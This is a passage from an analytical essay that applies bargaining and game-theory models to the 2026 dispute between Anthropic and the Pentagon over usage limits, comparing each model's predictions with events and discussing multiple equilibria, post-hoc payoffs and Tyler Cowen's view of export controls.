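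Training a frontier model in-house would be much more expensive. Grogan cites Amodei's 2024 projection that a single training run would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. That is 50 to 100 times the average yearly ceiling of Anthropic's Pentagon agreement. Grogan thinks such projections exaggerate the necessary cost and points to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported spending under $6 million to train a leading model in 2025. Even if a government could match that efficiency once, it would have to keep doing so as other models improved.

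The government's own computer systems further reduce the capability it gets from AI. One US official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed GenAI.mil's lack of AI agents and connections to other software, which a better model alone would not fix. Michael warned about relying on one model, asking what would have happened if the Pentagon's only supplier "hadn't kept up with the frontier". A government that relied on its own model would face the same danger.

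### The predictions and the record

The table below compares the main predictions with what happened. "Fits several" means that at least one competing explanation predicts the same event.

| Model | Prediction | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costless bargaining | The price adjusts and the efficient terms survive | No known offer of a discount or premium, and no deal | Miss |
| Alternating offers with full information | The parties agree at once | Talks lasted about six months and failed | Miss |
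| Hold-up by a sole supplier | The supplier demands better terms | Anthropic dropped most of its limits and kept two | Miss |
| Protection against hold-up | The buyer pays for other suppliers | The Pentagon signed several by May | Fits several |
| Rent extraction | The firm concedes and officials drop the threat | Anthropic refused and officials carried it out | Miss |
| Reputation for toughness | Later developers ask for fewer limits | Rivals accepted lawful use, but some obtained limits | Fits several |
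| Punishment by customers | Customers leave the accused firm | Some left, but total sales rose sharply | Mostly a miss |
| Public commitment by both sides | Neither can retreat, so talks fail | Talks failed, but continued after the announcement | Partial hit |
| Competing developers | A permissive rival takes the work | OpenAI signed within hours and others followed | Hit |
| Divided government | One part of the state undoes another's action | A court struck down one designation, and civilian agencies bought Claude | Hit |

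Of the two predictions that clearly came true, the one about rivals is more impressive. It is more specific, because it also explains why the government had little reason to reopen talks, whereas anyone familiar with American courts could have guessed that a judge might block a cabinet secretary. The prediction about rivals came true more slowly than the simplest model implies. According to MyJoyOnline, a former senior defence official told the BBC that there was initial concern about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI. By September Michael was saying that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster, but he had led the failed talks with Anthropic and was hardly neutral.

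The signatures are weaker evidence of deterrence than they seem. OpenAI said it had sought protections similar to Anthropic's, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), and it obtained stronger wording days after Anthropic's exclusion. A developer deterred by the exclusion would more likely have asked for less. OpenAI may have cared more about its users' anger than about what the government did to Anthropic.

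Public commitment has better support. In BBC Today's *Anthropic labelled a supply chain risk by Pentagon*, a person familiar with the company said the last talks failed partly because Trump and other officials had publicly berated Anthropic. This would fit a theory of audience costs if the criticism had made yielding more humiliating, but the talks could also have failed because Anthropic's leaders were angry.

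### More than one equilibrium

Some of these games have more than one equilibrium, even when every payoff is known. Contractors can all drop an excluded supplier or all keep it, and developers with moderate losses can all hold out or all give in. In an open-ended series of negotiations, a government can get developers to give in every year, or it can never exclude anyone.

According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players in a game that repeats without a known end can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the others can force on it. Because the theorem allows many outcomes, the players need some other way to settle on one. Thomas Schelling suggested that they look for a focal point, something obvious that each expects the other to notice. The standard "any lawful use" may be a focal point because it is simpler than a list of exceptions, and an earlier contract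 that both sides signed may be one too.

In *Contradictions within economic theory* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2023), the economist Asher Meir raises a more basic problem. He asks how everyone in the economy can already know the equilibrium when economists spend a lot of effort and computer time solving for it. Meir is writing about models of whole economies, but the question applies here too. One common answer is that people learn by playing similar games many times. That works for a buyer of office furniture, but Hegseth and Amodei had almost no earlier cases to learn from.

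### Payoffs chosen after the fact

Anthropic's refusal reveals less about its preferences than it seems to. If its leaders believed exclusion was certain, the game implies only that:

$$L > 30 + 50p - R$$

Anthropic may have refused because it cared deeply about the limits, expected to win in court or valued the good publicity, and a single observation cannot separate these explanations. Had it accepted, an economist could have reversed the inequality and concluded that it cared little about the limits. Because the model can fit either choice by changing $L$, it predicts neither. The running example has the same weakness, since anyone who knew the outcome could have picked figures that produce it.

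Trying many models on one case also makes it likely that at least one will fit by accident. If ten models each had an independent 30% chance of fitting the dispute by accident, the chance of at least one fitting would be $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%.

The models also leave out chance events. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) reports that talks stalled for weeks around the turn of the year, partly because Amodei was ill in December. By the time Michael wrote again on 14 January, Hegseth had issued the memo that made an exception for Anthropic much harder to grant. If Amodei and Michael had finished a draft before Christmas, the two sides might have agreed on a contract with the same preferences.

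The game also models a restriction as either present in a contract or absent. In practice, the parties can bargain over how often a model refuses. For example, Biddle found that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". The game may therefore leave out possible intermediate deals.

A fairer test would set the payoffs before looking at a new decision. The request for a rehearing offers a chance to do this, because a ruling would change $p$ without directly changing how much any developer dislikes dropping its limits. If the full court upholds the exclusion, the game predicts that fewer developers will insist on limits in their next Pentagon contracts. If they insist as often as before, fear of exclusion probably wasn't what had kept developers from insisting on limits.

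### Cowen on a different dispute

Cowen's June post on Marginal Revolution was about the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, though its title would suit the procurement game. Cowen disclosed in *A Dangerous Turn in AI* that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board.

Cowen listed constraints on the government rather than writing down a game. It needs the main AI companies to stay in business and wants their share sales to go reasonably well. It wants to use access to American models as a source of power abroad, but it can't easily control what foreign users do with them. It has to stay ahead of China, and it can't enforce a rule that only US citizens may use a model. Cowen also thought that it could not nationalise the companies and run them effectively, and that open-source models would keep improving.

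He guessed from this list that the government would strengthen some of its own systems and then allow Mythos back, perhaps with more safeguards. Anthropic regained permission to supply the models on 30 June, so he was right about their return. He also expected similar confrontations to recur, each weakening both the companies and the government. That looks less accurate for Anthropic, which held a record share sale in November.

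His method can also narrow down the equilibria in the procurement game. Seizing a frontier developer is a poor way to obtain a good model if the government can't run the company well, and terms that drive away most suppliers are a poor choice if it needs several. Discounts, permissive rivals and informal limits all remain possible under these constraints.

The alternatives also change during negotiations. Michael told reporters in September that the leading model changes "every month", or perhaps every week. In the combined game, a new rival that raises $w$ from 20 to 60 changes the government's best reply from taking the restricted deal to buying elsewhere, so a developer's correct solution in February could have been wrong by May.
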